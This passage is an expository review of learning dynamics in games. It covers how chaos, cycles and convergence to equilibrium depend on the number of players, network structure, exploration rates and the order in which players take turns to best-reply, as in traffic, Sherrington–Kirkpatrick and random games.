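and that the map is Li–Yorke chaotic for large a if b is outside this range. With α = 0.5, the range runs from a third to two thirds. For b = 0.3, the drivers would need a memory loss of more than 0.57, so that the day before yesterday counts less than half as much as yesterday. This makes traffic predictable, but it is no comfort to the drivers, who still swing from one road to the other.

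Metaxas and Sapsis add a rare accident on the first road. Drivers' belief about how likely it is rises gradually when that road carries more traffic, and they count the risk against that road. The state now has two dimensions, the share x and the belief. In simulations with b = 0.3 and a ≈ 15.5, the equilibrium was stable but coexisted with two chaotic attractors, and the boundaries between the sets of starting points leading to each of the three were fractal. Calculated Lyapunov exponents support calling the attractors chaotic. In the basic model, knowing that the equilibrium is stable is enough to predict where play will go. Here, one unusual day could tip a town with calm traffic into permanent chaos, even if the number of cars and the way people learn stay the same.

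### Should costs be divided by the number of drivers?

All the instability comes from a = βN growing with N. Researchers who study learning algorithms would usually divide the delays by N so that they lie between 0 and 1. If β stays the same after this division, a no longer depends on N, and more traffic has no effect on stability. The result may therefore be an artefact of the scale used for delays.

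Chotibut and colleagues reply that scaling costs only hides the problem, because the unit of measurement becomes the worst possible traffic jam, which grows with the city. They are right if only the unit changes. Drivers react to a minute of delay in the same way when a researcher records it as a fraction of that jam, so their β per unit has to be N times as large, and a stays the same.

But dividing by N can also describe a real difference in the roads or the drivers. If a city builds lanes in proportion to its traffic, delays depend only on the shares, and a stays constant. (The same question came up for Cournot's market, where new firms may or may not bring new capacity.) Or drivers may care about proportions, and treat a choice between 22 and 20 minutes like one between 11 and 10. Their β then falls as delays grow, so βD stays the same.

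Slower learning is another possible remedy. A standard learning rate is 1/√t on day t, which eventually becomes small enough for any fixed amount of traffic. With b = 0.3 and 100,000 cars, though, a falls below the threshold only after about 11,000 days, or 30 years. Chotibut and colleagues add that if traffic grows in proportion to √t, it can stay chaotic forever. Traffic would have to double every time the number of days quadruples, which is plausible for a while but not indefinitely.

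Drivers can avoid slow convergence by adjusting β to the traffic. The map depends on β and N only through their product, so drivers who halve β when traffic doubles converge in the same number of days as before. Near the equilibrium, setting β = 1/D makes the error factor zero. The 30-year wait occurs because the schedule doesn't account for how long the delays are. A company that designs a navigation app could measure D and set the step accordingly, but individual commuters have no obvious reason to do so.

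Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations of wireless network selection as evidence from practice. When 20 mobile devices chose among three networks, multiplicative weights and a related algorithm failed to settle and did worse than a simple greedy rule. The researchers who ran the simulations blamed slow stabilisation. This supports the point about waiting times but isn't evidence of chaos.

The version in which N matters fits commuters on existing roads, where capacity is fixed for years and drivers care about how many minutes the trip takes. It also fits devices that share a fixed number of wireless channels, if their software reacts to absolute delays. The normalised version fits a cloud service that adds servers as customers arrive, or algorithms whose designers scale all payoffs to between 0 and 1. Even for commuters, the threshold of 9,000 cars is probably too low, because most people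 don't reconsider their route every day. If a random tenth of drivers reconsider each day, the threshold rises roughly tenfold.

The result does not require many drivers. Chotibut and colleagues trace it to a game with two drivers and two roads, in which Palaiopanos and co-authors had already found Li–Yorke chaos for large enough learning rates. When both drivers start with the same probabilities, they follow the same one-line map, in which the parameter a is proportional to how steeply delays rise. Traffic becomes unstable when delays are large relative to β, and adding drivers is one way to increase delays.

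A two-player model can therefore reproduce the crowd's behaviour if its travel times are those of the whole crowd. Studying real cars two at a time would miss this behaviour, even though total delay is a sum over pairs. Each car adds about 0.4 seconds to the journey of every other car on the first road, but two drivers alone on the roads would hardly react to such a small delay, and their behaviour would not suggest that 12,000 drivers could never settle into a stable pattern.

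## Many players who interact only in pairs

If payoffs come only from pairs and the pairs differ, a large group might be more stable. For example, a company may gain by doing what one partner does and the opposite of what another does, so the partners' influences partly cancel. The delay on a crowded road is also a sum over pairs of cars, but extra cars can still make traffic unstable because they all influence a driver's choice in the same direction.

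Modellers have a practical reason to hope so, because pairwise games require far fewer payoff numbers. With ten players and ten actions each, a general game requires a hundred billion numbers and a pairwise game 9,000. Adding an eleventh player raises these counts to 1.1 trillion and 11,000. With 100 players and two actions each, a general game requires about 10³² numbers and a pairwise game 39,600.

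Learning is also easier to calculate. In the ten-player pairwise game, an action's average payoff is a sum of 90 terms instead of an average over a billion combinations.

But players can still fail to settle in a game that is short to write down. Suppose Ann wants to show the same side of a coin as Ben, Ben wants to show the same side as Cara, and Cara wants to show the opposite side from Ann. Each wins 1 when they get what they want and loses 1 otherwise. Only one person in each pair cares about the result, so any two of them playing alone soon settle. When all three play, each player's change leads another to change, in a loop. If they learn in small steps, they settle on showing each side half the time when α/β is above 0.5. Below that, their probabilities cycle forever from almost any starting point.

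### The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game

The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game does the same on a larger scale. It is named after a model of magnets in which every atom pulls every other atom towards or away from its own direction, with random strength. Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud introduced the game in *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions* (2023) as a simple model of a complex economy. Desmond Chan and Tobias Galla rebuilt it from two-player payoff tables in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* and let the players learn by the formula with α and β.

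Each of n players has two actions, + and −, and plays a two-player game with each of the others. A player can't treat opponents differently: whatever action they choose in a round applies to all n − 1 games. Let mᵢ be player i's probability of + minus the probability of −, so that m is 0 for a fair coin and 1 or −1 for a certain choice. Let Aᵢⱼ be the amount that player i gains by matching player j instead of doing the opposite. If it is negative, i would rather differ from j. With small steps, and up to the choice of time unit, learning follows

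dmᵢ/dt = (1 − mᵢ²) [Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ mⱼ − (α/β) ln((1 + mᵢ)/(1 − mᵢ))]

The sum is the influence of the other players, and the logarithm is the usual effect of memory loss, which moves every player back towards choosing the two actions with equal probability.

Chan and Galla draw the numbers Aᵢⱼ from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ/√(n − 1). Here, the competition parameter Γ is the correlation between Aᵢⱼ and Aⱼᵢ. At Γ = 1, the members of each pair either both want to match or both want to differ. At Γ = −1, every pair plays a version of matching pennies. Because each pair has its own separate contest, all the players in a large group can be strongly opposed to one another, unlike in a general random game.

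If everyone tosses a fair coin, nobody has a reason to change. To see whether this state is stable, take all the m's to be small. The logarithm is then about 2mᵢ, and the equation becomes

dmᵢ/dt ≈ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ mⱼ − 2(α/β) mᵢ

In a large random group, the other players' pull makes the fastest-growing pattern of deviations grow at a rate of (1 + Γ)σ. Friction shrinks every pattern at a rate of 2α/β. The players therefore settle if

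α/β > (1 + Γ)σ/2

Above this threshold, each game has a single resting point. Below it, the result depends on Γ. When interests mostly align (Γ > 0), there are many resting points, and where the players start determines which one they reach. When interests mostly conflict (Γ < 0), play usually doesn't settle. Galla and Farmer found the same three kinds of behaviour in games with two players and 50 actions each.

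Simulations with 100 players agree well with the threshold, which is α/β = 0.25 for Γ = −0.5 and σ = 1. In one example with α/β = 0.3, all 100 players ended up choosing each action with probability 1/2. With the same payoffs and α/β = 0.1, their probabilities kept changing irregularly. Chan and Galla also ran 20 games for each of many settings, with 40 starting points per game and up to 50,000 rounds. Above the threshold, learning nearly always led to a unique resting point. They call the irregular motion below it "potentially chaotic", which is fair because their test for convergence can't distinguish chaos from a long cycle or very slow settling.

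Kianercy and Galstyan's theorem implies that none of the 4,950 pairs in this group could behave irregularly on its own. Someone who studied each pair separately would have every payoff right and still expect the group to settle.

### Players with a favourite action

In the game so far, neither action has an advantage of its own, because both have the same average payoff against an opponent who tosses a coin. Chan and Galla also studied players with a built-in preference for one action, whose strength is random with standard deviation Δ. This makes play more stable. With Γ = −0.5, σ = 1 and Δ = 0.5, the players settled at α/β = 0.2, where players without preferences would not. At α/β = 0.05, their behaviour was still irregular.

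When the players settle, each one uses their favourite action more than half the time, and those with strong preferences use it almost always. For these players, the factor 1 − m² in the learning equation is close to zero, so they hardly react to what others do and pass on few disturbances.

The following calculation isn't in the paper. If all four of a player's payoffs in each two-player game are independent random numbers of the same typical size, Δ equals σ. At Γ = 0, the paper's stability condition then gives a threshold of about 0.20σ, instead of 0.50σ for a game without built-in preferences. Games without these preferences are therefore a special case, in which players need more forgetting to settle than a typical group does.

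In another version, some players always take part with a fixed action, while others, called speculators, decide each round whether to take part. If taking part is free, play becomes less stable as the share of speculators rises, as expected, because only speculators adapt. If taking part has a cost, adding speculators makes play less stable at first, but once they make up most of the group, adding more can make it stable again. This is possibly because speculators profit from the players who can't react, so they mostly stay out when few of those players are left.

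### What each new opponent adds

The threshold (1 + Γ)σ/2 doesn't contain n, but this is because of the way the model sets payoffs. The standard deviation of Aᵢⱼ is σ/√(n − 1), so the stakes in each pair shrink as the group grows. Physicists use this scaling to keep the total influence on each player finite in an infinite group. If the payoffs from each pair instead keep a fixed standard deviation s, then σ = s√(n − 1), and the threshold becomes

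α/β = (1 + Γ)s√(n − 1)/2

The table gives it for Γ = 0 and s = 1, along with the threshold for players whose preferences are as strong as random payoff tables would produce.

| Threshold for α/β | 26 players | 101 players | 401 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No preferences** | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| **Random preferences (Δ = σ)** | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Sanders and colleagues found the same square-root growth in general random games, but only by making players more sensitive to payoffs as the group grew. In pairwise games it appears even when that sensitivity, β, stays fixed. The outcome against one opponent doesn't change the stakes against another, so payoff differences add up instead of averaging out. Their claim that more players make learning less stable therefore has a firmer basis in pairwise games than in the general games they studied.

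The effect of adding players still depends on whether new relationships change the stakes in existing ones. If a firm signs another supply contract as large as its existing ones, the stakes in each pair stay the same and the threshold rises. If someone divides ten hours a week equally among their colleagues, and payoffs are proportional to time, each new colleague reduces the stakes with all the others. Then σ is proportional to 1/√(n − 1), and larger groups are less prone to chaos.

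### Settling without finding the best arrangement

Unlike Chan and Galla's players, those in the original game react to their opponents' actual moves rather than to probabilities, and their scores are running averages. Longer memory therefore makes them react less to the latest round. Garnier-Brun and colleagues mostly studied players who always choose the action with the better score, which corresponds to infinite β.

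When such players remember only the last round (α = 1), two people who both want to match but start with different actions will both switch every round and never match. In large groups with aligned interests, about half of the players also switch every round, while the other half keep the same action. In groups whose interests conflict almost completely, play repeats every four rounds, as it does when two players of matching pennies best-reply to the last round. At intermediate values of Γ, from roughly −0.4 to 0.4, play in large groups keeps changing without repeating.

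The number of players also affects how long the wandering lasts. A finite group has finitely many combinations of actions, so players who remember only the last round must eventually repeat themselves. But unless their interests align perfectly, the time this takes appears to grow exponentially with n. A small group may soon settle into a fixed arrangement or a short cycle, while a large one with the same statistics is still wandering when observation ends.

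A longer memory helps groups with aligned interests. When Γ is close to 1 and α is small, they usually reach a pure Nash equilibrium, in which nobody wants to switch. At Γ = 1, the number of these equilibria grows like exp(0.2n), or about 450 million for 100 players. Most of them have average payoffs around 33% below the best possible, but learners end up only about 8% below it. Doing better would require a central planner who knew every payoff and had computing time that grows exponentially with n.

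It is hard to predict which players will do well. When Garnier-Brun and colleagues restarted the same game from a different point, the correlation between a player's payoffs in the two runs fell towards zero as the number of players n grew, roughly as n^(−0.85). They also expect that in a large enough group, a tiny change in the payoffs would change who does well and who does badly. By analogy with magnets, they conjecture that changing the payoffs by a fraction f has this effect once n is much larger than 1/f³. For a 10% change, that means groups of well over a thousand. This is indeterminacy rather than chaos, since each group comes to rest, but it limits prediction just as much, because nobody can measure the payoffs in a real group of thousands to within a few per cent.

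A little randomness in people's choices raises the average payoff, because it helps the group escape poor arrangements. It also means no arrangement is permanent. The group stays close to one for a long time, then moves to a completely different one, and each stay tends to be longer than the last. An outsider could easily think an external event caused the move.

*Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026), a review of economics from a physicist's point of view, concludes from this game that complex situations in general are unlearnable. "Unlearnable" here covers two different outcomes. Players with conflicting interests may never settle, which makes them hard to predict, while players with aligned interests settle within about 8% of the best possible result, which would satisfy most organisations.

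The game also becomes easy if everyone gains a little from siding with the majority. The random influences of n players add up to a total proportional to √n, while a shared incentive adds up in proportion to n. In a group of 10,000, an incentive to match can start pulling the players towards one action even if it is only a hundredth as large as the typical random payoff in each pair. With a much stronger incentive, everybody soon makes the same choice.

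### Only neighbours count

In the games so far, every player plays with every other, but few people deal with everyone in a large group. On a network, each player plays only with their neighbours, and the network can grow without anyone having more neighbours. On a ring, for example, each player has two neighbours, however many players there are.

Hussain proved that learning in small steps converges to a single resting point on any network if players explore enough. The amount needed depends on how far the interests of linked players coincide. For each linked pair, add the two players' payoffs for every combination of actions and put the totals in a table. The strength of their common interest, C, is the largest factor by which this table, used as a matrix, can stretch a vector. It is zero if the pair's game is zero-sum. With C taken from the pair for which it is largest, a sufficient condition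 is

α/β > ½ × C × (largest number of neighbours)

With 50 players who are all linked, each has 49 neighbours, and the right-hand side is 24.5C. On a ring, each player has two neighbours, so it is C regardless of the number of players. For example, in rock-paper-scissors with tie payoffs of −0.1 and 0.05, the totals are −0.05 for ties and zero otherwise, so C = 0.05. The condition then requires α/β to exceed 1.225 in the fully linked group and 0.05 on the ring.

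*Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023) outlines the proof. Exploration acts like a bonus for playing evenly, which pulls any two states of the group towards each other with a strength of at least α/β. The games on the network can push the two states apart with a strength of at most C/2 times the largest number of neighbours. If the pull is stronger than the push, there can be only one resting point, and every path leads to it.

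Common interests are the problem because they can reinforce a change in play. When two players both want to match, a move by one makes the same move more attractive to the other, which encourages the first to go further. In a zero-sum game, one player loses whatever the other gains from such a change, and the two effects cancel in the proof.

Pairwise zero-sum games therefore converge on any network with any positive amount of exploration. This applies to the triangle of ordinary rock-paper-scissors players in the first section, whose play is chaotic under the replicator equation, where memory is perfect. If the players forget, however slowly, and adjust in small enough steps, they end up choosing each action a third of the time. The threshold in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game is likewise zero at Γ = −1.

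### How cautious the condition is

The condition guarantees a single resting point, so it excludes harmless cases as well as chaotic ones, and failing it is no evidence of chaos. In the coordination game from the first section, two players each win 1 if their coins match and lose 1 if they don't. C is 4, so the condition requires α/β to be above 2, but there is a single resting point whenever α/β is above 1. Even below 1 there is no chaos, because the players settle on mostly heads or mostly tails.

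The condition can also be far too strict. Suppose two people play matching pennies and each receives 1 for turning up. The bonus doesn't affect learning, so they still settle with any positive exploration. But their payoffs now add up to 2 in all four outcomes, which makes C = 4 and raises the required exploration from zero to 2. Anyone who applies the condition should first remove payments that don't depend on a player's own choice.

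Hussain and Belardinelli asked what typically happens instead, by drawing the payoffs of each two-player game at random. They assumed that every player has the same number of neighbours, d, and very many actions. The total number of players doesn't appear in their stability condition at all. When linked players' payoffs are uncorrelated, the condition reduces to a short formula, by the same steps as for general random games:

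α/β = √(e × d)

The threshold is 2.3 on any ring and 11.5 for 50 players who are all linked. It is measured in standard deviations of an action's average payoff against one neighbour who plays every action with equal probability. Going from the ring to the full network multiplies this threshold by about 5, whereas the threshold in Hussain's worst-case condition rises by a factor of 24.5.

In Hussain and Belardinelli's simulations, each player had 50 actions and learned for 75,000 rounds. The amount of exploration needed for learning to settle stayed the same as players joined a ring, but kept rising in fully linked groups. They also simulated 50 players of rock-paper-scissors with unequal ties. Play settled at α/β ≈ 0.3 on a ring, but the fully linked group needed a much higher ratio. They point out that the runs that failed to settle may have been cycling or slow to settle rather than chaotic.

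### Irregular networks

Real networks are less regular than rings. In a star, one central player interacts with all the others, who interact only with the centre. The largest number of neighbours is then n − 1, the same as in a group where everyone is linked. But if every linked pair plays the same game, Hussain can replace this number with a smaller one that measures how strongly a disturbance grows as it spreads through the network. For a star of 50 players, the replacement is √(n − 1) = 7 instead of 49. It is smaller because a disturbance that reaches an outer player can only go back to the centre.

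Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, studied networks in which any two players are linked with the same probability. Their bound on the effective number of neighbours is the average number of neighbours plus a margin for random variation. With 200 players and a 5% probability of a link, the average is 10, and the bound that holds with 95% probability is 29. If all 200 players were linked to each other, it would be 199. With a million players who have ten neighbours on average, the bound is only about 40. It rises because a larger network is more likely to contain a player with unusually many neighbours.

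The simulations agree with this. In rock-paper-scissors with unequal ties, groups of more than 150 players settled at α/β below 2 when any two players had a 5% probability of being linked. When the probability was 75%, groups of only 25 could fail to settle. Each player had about 7 neighbours in the larger groups and 18 in the smaller ones, so the number of neighbours predicts stability better than the number of players.

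Another simulation had 200 players in five communities, some with many internal links and some with few. At the same level of exploration, players' strategies tended to fluctuate less in the sparse communities than in the dense ones. Strategies can therefore be nearly stable in one part of a network while they keep changing in another, so sampling only a stable community would give the wrong impression of the whole network.

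### Counting links or sharing them out

All these thresholds are for the case where each additional neighbour adds a full game's worth of payoffs. If a player instead has a fixed amount of time or money to divide among their d neighbours, each payoff is 1/d as large. The next table covers both cases, for identical and for random games.

| How the threshold changes with the number of neighbours, d | Each link adds its full payoff | A fixed total is divided among links |
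|---|---|---|
| **Same coordination game on every link** | proportional to d | no change |
| **Independent random games** | proportional to √d | proportional to 1/√d |

In the worst case, dividing a fixed total removes the difference between 50 linked players and a ring, since both need α/β to be above ½C. This matters most to designers of systems of learning programs, who often decide both who interacts and how to scale the payoffs. Leonte and colleagues suggest limiting the number of links, for example by shortening the communication range of robots in a swarm. The designers could also average each robot's payoff over its neighbours, which would make it less sensitive to each one, much as if it explored more.

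Players who explore a lot often choose actions that they know to be worse. Hussain calculated exactly how far the resting point is from a Nash equilibrium. For example, a player who uses one of two actions 90% of the time at the resting point could gain 0.22 × α/β per round by always using it. This gain is zero if the player uses all actions equally, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the resting point is the Nash equilibrium.

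One remedy is to start with a lot of exploration and then reduce it step by step, each time for the player with the most to gain from switching strategies. The process stops when play no longer converges, and the players keep the last resting point they reached. In 500 random games on rings of 15 players, this tended to bring the players closer to a Nash equilibrium. But somebody has to coordinate the process, which is easier for a designer than for a group of rivals.

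### What pairs leave out

As the first section noted, a project that needs several contributors can't be written as a pairwise game. Suppose members of a large population meet in random groups of three, and a project succeeds if at least two of the three contribute. Success is worth 10 to everyone in the group, and contributing costs 4. A person's contribution makes a difference only if exactly one of the other two contributes. If a share x of the population contributes, this happens with probability 2x(1 − x), so the average gain from contributing is

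20x(1 − x) − 4

The gain is zero at x ≈ 0.28 and x ≈ 0.72. If fewer than 28% of people contribute, contributing dies out. If more than 28% do, the share moves to 72% and stays there.

If the same people meet only in pairs, a model can have either a minimum share that contributors need to survive or a stable mixture of contributors and free riders, but not both. With two strategies, the difference between their payoffs is then linear in x, so it crosses zero at most once.

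*Evolutionary games in the multiverse* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2010) derives the maximum number of equilibria for groups of any size. With two strategies and groups of d players (d is now the group size), the payoff difference is a polynomial of degree d − 1, so both strategies can survive together at up to d − 1 equilibria, which alternate between stable and unstable. With k strategies, all of them can survive together at up to (d − 1)^(k − 1) isolated equilibria, compared with one for pairs. A game with four players and three strategies can have nine, and *Evolutionary dynamics of complex multiple games* gives an example in which four of the nine are stable.

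These are maximums, and most games have far fewer. When Gokhale and Traulsen drew payoffs at random, only about 24% of games with four players and three strategies had two or more such equilibria. For games with two strategies, Duong, Tran and Han (2018), in *On the distribution of the number of internal equilibria in random evolutionary games*, derived a formula for the probability of each possible number of equilibria. An analyst who uses a pairwise model will therefore often get the number of equilibria right, but won't be able to tell from the model when it is wrong.

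The limit of one equilibrium for pairs counts only equilibria at which every strategy is in use, so it is consistent with the 450 million equilibria of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game. In that game, all players normally randomise at just one equilibrium, where everyone tosses a fair coin. In the others, each player has committed to one action.

Group effects can also change how the number of players affects stability. Ecologists call these effects higher-order interactions, as when one species alters how strongly a second affects a third. In a variation on the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game, payoffs come only from groups of three, so the pull on player i is a sum of terms Aᵢⱼₖ mⱼ mₖ instead of Aᵢⱼ mⱼ. When everyone is close enough to tossing a fair coin, each term contains the product of two small numbers and is negligible next to the friction from memory loss. Tossing fair coins is therefore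 stable for any positive α/β, however many players there are and however large the payoffs.

In this variation, the number of players matters for larger disturbances. If all the m's have a typical size m and each Aᵢⱼₖ has a standard deviation of one, the pull is about m² √((n − 1)(n − 2)/2), while the friction is about 2(α/β)m. For α/β = 1, the pull exceeds the friction when m is above roughly 0.30 in a group of 11, or roughly 0.03 in a group of 101. Adding players doesn't make the state unstable, but a smaller disturbance may be enough to upset it. If there are also pairwise payoffs, they alone determine whether small disturbances die out, and the threshold can again grow with the number of players.

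## Taking turns to best-reply: where more players help

In the random games of Sanders and colleagues, all players adjust their probabilities at once, and Cournot's firms all reply in the same round. In many disputes, though, each party holds one definite position, and the parties change positions one at a time in response to the others. When players take turns and always switch to their best reply, adding players usually makes an equilibrium easier to reach, as long as the order of turns is at least partly random. An equilibrium is hard to reach when there are only two players and many actions.

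### A map of best replies

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each show one side of a coin. Ann wants to show heads if Ben shows tails and Cara shows heads, and tails in every other case. Ben always wants to differ from Cara. Cara wants to match Ben when Ann shows tails, but to differ from him when Ann shows heads.

The best-response graph of a game has one point for each outcome. An arrow runs from one outcome to another if a single player can get there by switching to their best reply. In the table, TTH means that Ann and Ben show tails and Cara shows heads.

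| Outcome | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|
| **HHH** | THH (Ann switches), HTH (Ben), HHT (Cara) |
| **HHT** | THT (Ann) |
| **HTH** | nowhere |
| **HTT** | TTT (Ann), HHT (Ben), HTH (Cara) |
| **THH** | TTH (Ben) |
| **THT** | THH (Cara) |
| **TTH** | HTH (Ann), TTT (Cara) |
| **TTT** | THT (Ben) |

The only pure equilibrium here is HTH, where no player gains by switching. While Ann shows tails, Ben and Cara are playing matching pennies, and their best replies cycle from THH to TTH, TTT, THT and back to THH. Play can leave this cycle only at TTH, where Ann would rather switch to heads.

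Whether play leaves the cycle depends on the order of moves. If the players start at THH and always move in the order Ann, Ben, Cara, it is Cara's turn whenever play is at TTH, so they cycle forever. In the order Ann, Cara, Ben, they reach the equilibrium on the fourth turn. If a fair draw decides each turn, Ann and Cara are equally likely to move play on from TTH, so each time around the cycle has a 50% chance of ending at the equilibrium. Reaching it from THH then takes 15 turns on average. The example has the same structure as one in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021).

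A two-player model would be misleading here. An analyst who studied only Ben and Cara, and assumed that Ann would keep showing tails, would predict an endless cycle, although the three players can settle. If the analyst assumed instead that Ann would keep showing heads, the model would have two equilibria, but at one of them (HHT) Ann would switch to tails on her next turn.

### Most games with a pure equilibrium are connected

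A game is connected if it has at least one pure equilibrium and you can follow arrows from any non-equilibrium outcome to every pure equilibrium. Ann, Ben and Cara's game is connected. Even from HHT, where only Ann wants to move, play can go through THT, THH and TTH to HTH.

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) examines how common such games are. It considers games without ties and weights every possible set of preferences equally, which is equivalent to drawing all payoffs independently at random. It proves that when the number of actions k is small compared with √n, at most a fraction e^(−cn) of the games with a pure equilibrium are not connected, where c is a positive constant. The theorem doesn't give the value of c, but in simulations of 10,000 games per setting, nearly all games were connected even with few players and few actions.

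This happens even though larger games are more likely to have cycles. If ten players have two actions each and all but two of them keep their actions fixed, the remaining two-player game has a best-reply cycle with probability 1/8. The ten-player game contains 1,280 such games that are independent of one another, so the probability that none of them has a cycle is (7/8)^1280, or about 10⁻⁷⁴.

Extra players can break a cycle that two players alone would repeat forever. Each of the other n − 2 players has a chance to break a four-step cycle at each of its four outcomes. If every player has two actions, the probability that one of these other players has no reason to switch at a given outcome is 1/2. The probability that none of them has a reason to switch at any of the four outcomes is therefore (1/2)^(4(n−2)), which is 1 in 16 for three players, 1 in 256 for four and about 1 in 4 billion for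 ten.

An exit may lead only to another trap, so the theorem needs a further argument. With ten players and two actions each, a typical outcome has about five arrows leading in and five leading out. Johnston and colleagues showed that when n is large, nearly all outcomes have many arrows in both directions, and that these well-connected outcomes can all reach one another. They also showed that the few remaining outcomes almost always connect to this large group. A pure equilibrium has arrows leading in from every player's alternative actions, so it is easy to reach.

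Connectedness does not determine which equilibrium play will reach. In large random games, the number of pure equilibria approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean one, so about 37% of games have none, 37% have exactly one and 26% have several. When a connected game has several, all of them remain within reach until play arrives at one, so the starting point doesn't determine the outcome as it does in the coordination game from the first section. Someone who controlled the order of turns could steer the group to whichever equilibrium they preferred.

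### Why two players are the hard case

Games in which players have many actions need a separate analysis, which *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) provides. Among games with a pure equilibrium, the share that are not connected approaches 100% for two players, about 1.3% for three and 0.002% for four as the number of actions grows.

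These numbers come from working backwards from an equilibrium. A line is a set of k outcomes that differ only in one player's action. One outcome on the line is that player's best reply, and the other k − 1 have arrows leading to it. A pure equilibrium is the best reply on all n of its lines. Each of the other outcomes on those lines lies on n − 1 further lines and is the best reply on each of them with probability 1/k. So when k is large, each line leads back to about n − 1 new lines on average.

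This works like a family tree in which each person has n − 1 children on average. The probability η that such a tree eventually dies out is the smallest solution of

η = exp((n − 1)(η − 1))

With two players, the average is one child and η = 1, so every tree dies out, and only a small share of outcomes can reach any given equilibrium. With three players, the average is two and η ≈ 0.203. An equilibrium is cut off from most of the game only if all three of its trees die out, which has a probability of 0.203³, or about 0.8%. Games with at least one pure equilibrium have 1.58 of them on average, which gives the 1.3%. Johnston and colleagues also proved that the connected share approaches 100% as players are added, however many actions each has.

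In a two-player game, each action has exactly one best reply, so when players alternate best replies, the starting point determines the whole path of play. That path must end in either a pure equilibrium or a repeating cycle. Heinrich and colleagues derived the exact probability that it ends in an equilibrium, which is close to √(π/k) when each player has a large number of actions, k. The probability is 48% with ten actions each, about 17% with 100 and about 6% with 1,000. Choosing who moves at random doesn't raise this probability, because a player who gets two turns in a row has nothing to change on the second. Play visits the same outcomes but takes twice as long on average.

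Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, find that the expected number of loops, counting equilibria as the shortest loops, grows like half the natural logarithm of k. A game with 100 actions per player therefore has two or three on average. The length of the longest loop is of order √k. These results hold both for independent payoffs and for zero-sum games, but in zero-sum games almost none of the loops are equilibria. About one in 9,000 random zero-sum games with ten actions per player has a pure equilibrium.

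If the two players always receive the same payoff, there are no cycles, but with 50 actions each there are about 25 pure equilibria on average. Players who take turns will certainly settle on one of them, though it is again hard to predict which. Karelas and colleagues cite a proof that covers players whose interests overlap only partly. It applies to two-player games in which the players' payoffs for each outcome are equal with some fixed probability and otherwise independent. However small that probability is, if it isn't zero, best replies reach a pure equilibrium in nearly all such games when there are enough actions.

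Two players can also avoid getting stuck if they accept any improvement instead of insisting on the best one. Karelas and colleagues report a result by Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza that such players nearly always find a pure equilibrium, if one exists, in large two-player games with independent payoffs.

### Fixed and random order

With more than two players, adding players helps only if the order of moves is random. Heinrich and colleagues proved that when players always move in the same order, the probability of reaching a pure equilibrium goes to zero as players or actions are added. For n players with k actions each, it falls like 1/√(kⁿ⁻¹), apart from factors that change more slowly. Here kⁿ⁻¹ is the number of combinations of opponents' actions that a player can face. In their simulations, games with the same number of combinations reached equilibrium about equally often, even when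 the number of players differed. For example, three players with ten actions each face as many combinations as two players with 100 each.

For three and four players, the fixed-order figures in the next table come from this rule of thumb, and the random-order figures are the levels at which success settled in the simulations.

| Chance of reaching a pure equilibrium, ten actions each | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players |
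|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed order** | 48% | about 17% | about 6% |
| **Random order** | 48% | about 63% | about 63% |

Since only about 63% of large random games have a pure equilibrium, random order finds one in almost every game that has one. Heinrich and colleagues conjectured this for players with more than two actions, and the connectivity theorems have since proved it for large groups. The theorems also show that for three players with very many actions, random order fails to find a pure equilibrium in at most 1.3% of the games that have one.

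Heinrich and colleagues also simulated an intermediate case and found intermediate results. Three players repeated a randomly drawn schedule of turns, in which everyone appeared at least once but some could appear more often. Longer schedules led to an equilibrium more often, but when play reached one, it took longer on average. There seems to be a trade-off between finding equilibria reliably and quickly.

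No one has to draw lots if, in each round, each player best-replies with some fixed probability and otherwise repeats their last action. Several players may then move at once, but sometimes only one does, so any path of arrows has a chance of occurring. H. Peyton Young proved that this rule eventually reaches a pure equilibrium in every game where each outcome has a path to one, which includes all connected games. Each player needs to know only their own preferences and what everyone did in the last round.

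Taking turns also brings Cournot's four firms to equilibrium. If they start at 17 but reply one after another, the first moves to 19.5, the others move to 18.25, 17.63 and 17.31, and the errors shrink from there. In this market even a fixed order works, for any number of firms, because every best reply raises the same shared quantity, called a potential, so best replies cannot form a cycle. Games with a potential are extremely rare among random games, but they include many models of traffic congestion, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge. A count that gives every set of preferences equal weight may not reflect how often people face each kind of game.

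### Cycles as a warning sign

In two-player games, best-reply cycles also predict how often learners who don't take turns fail to reach equilibrium. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* tests this on 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player, using 100 starting points for each game. The predicted failure rate for a game is the total length of its cycles divided by the total length of its cycles and pure equilibria, with each equilibrium counted as length 1. For example, a game with one pure equilibrium and one cycle in which each player uses two actions has a predicted failure rate of 2/(2 + 1), or 67%.

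The prediction did well for all six learning rules in the study, which included fictitious play, the replicator equation and experience-weighted attraction with and without noise. When games with the same set of loops were grouped, the weighted R² between predicted and actual failure to settle was above 0.75 for every rule. This result describes averages, and individual games can behave differently. Learners who failed to settle didn't follow the cycles closely, and their behaviour was typically chaotic. The study suggests that cycles are a sign of complicated payoffs rather than the path that learners take.

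Cycles become dominant as actions are added, unless the players' interests are strongly aligned. With 30 actions each and uncorrelated payoffs, 84% of games have at least one cycle and 36% have no pure equilibrium. Conflict between the players also makes cycles more common. Even with ten actions each, only 2.7% of games have no cycles when the correlation between payoffs is −0.7.

Near-ties explain part of the remaining error. Suppose a player's best reply in a cycle is worth 16 and an alternative is worth 15. A learner who explores or remembers past payoffs may choose the alternative and end up at an equilibrium. When the study set every best reply's payoff to 1 and all other payoffs to 0, the near-ties disappeared, and the prediction became almost perfect for every rule except fictitious play.

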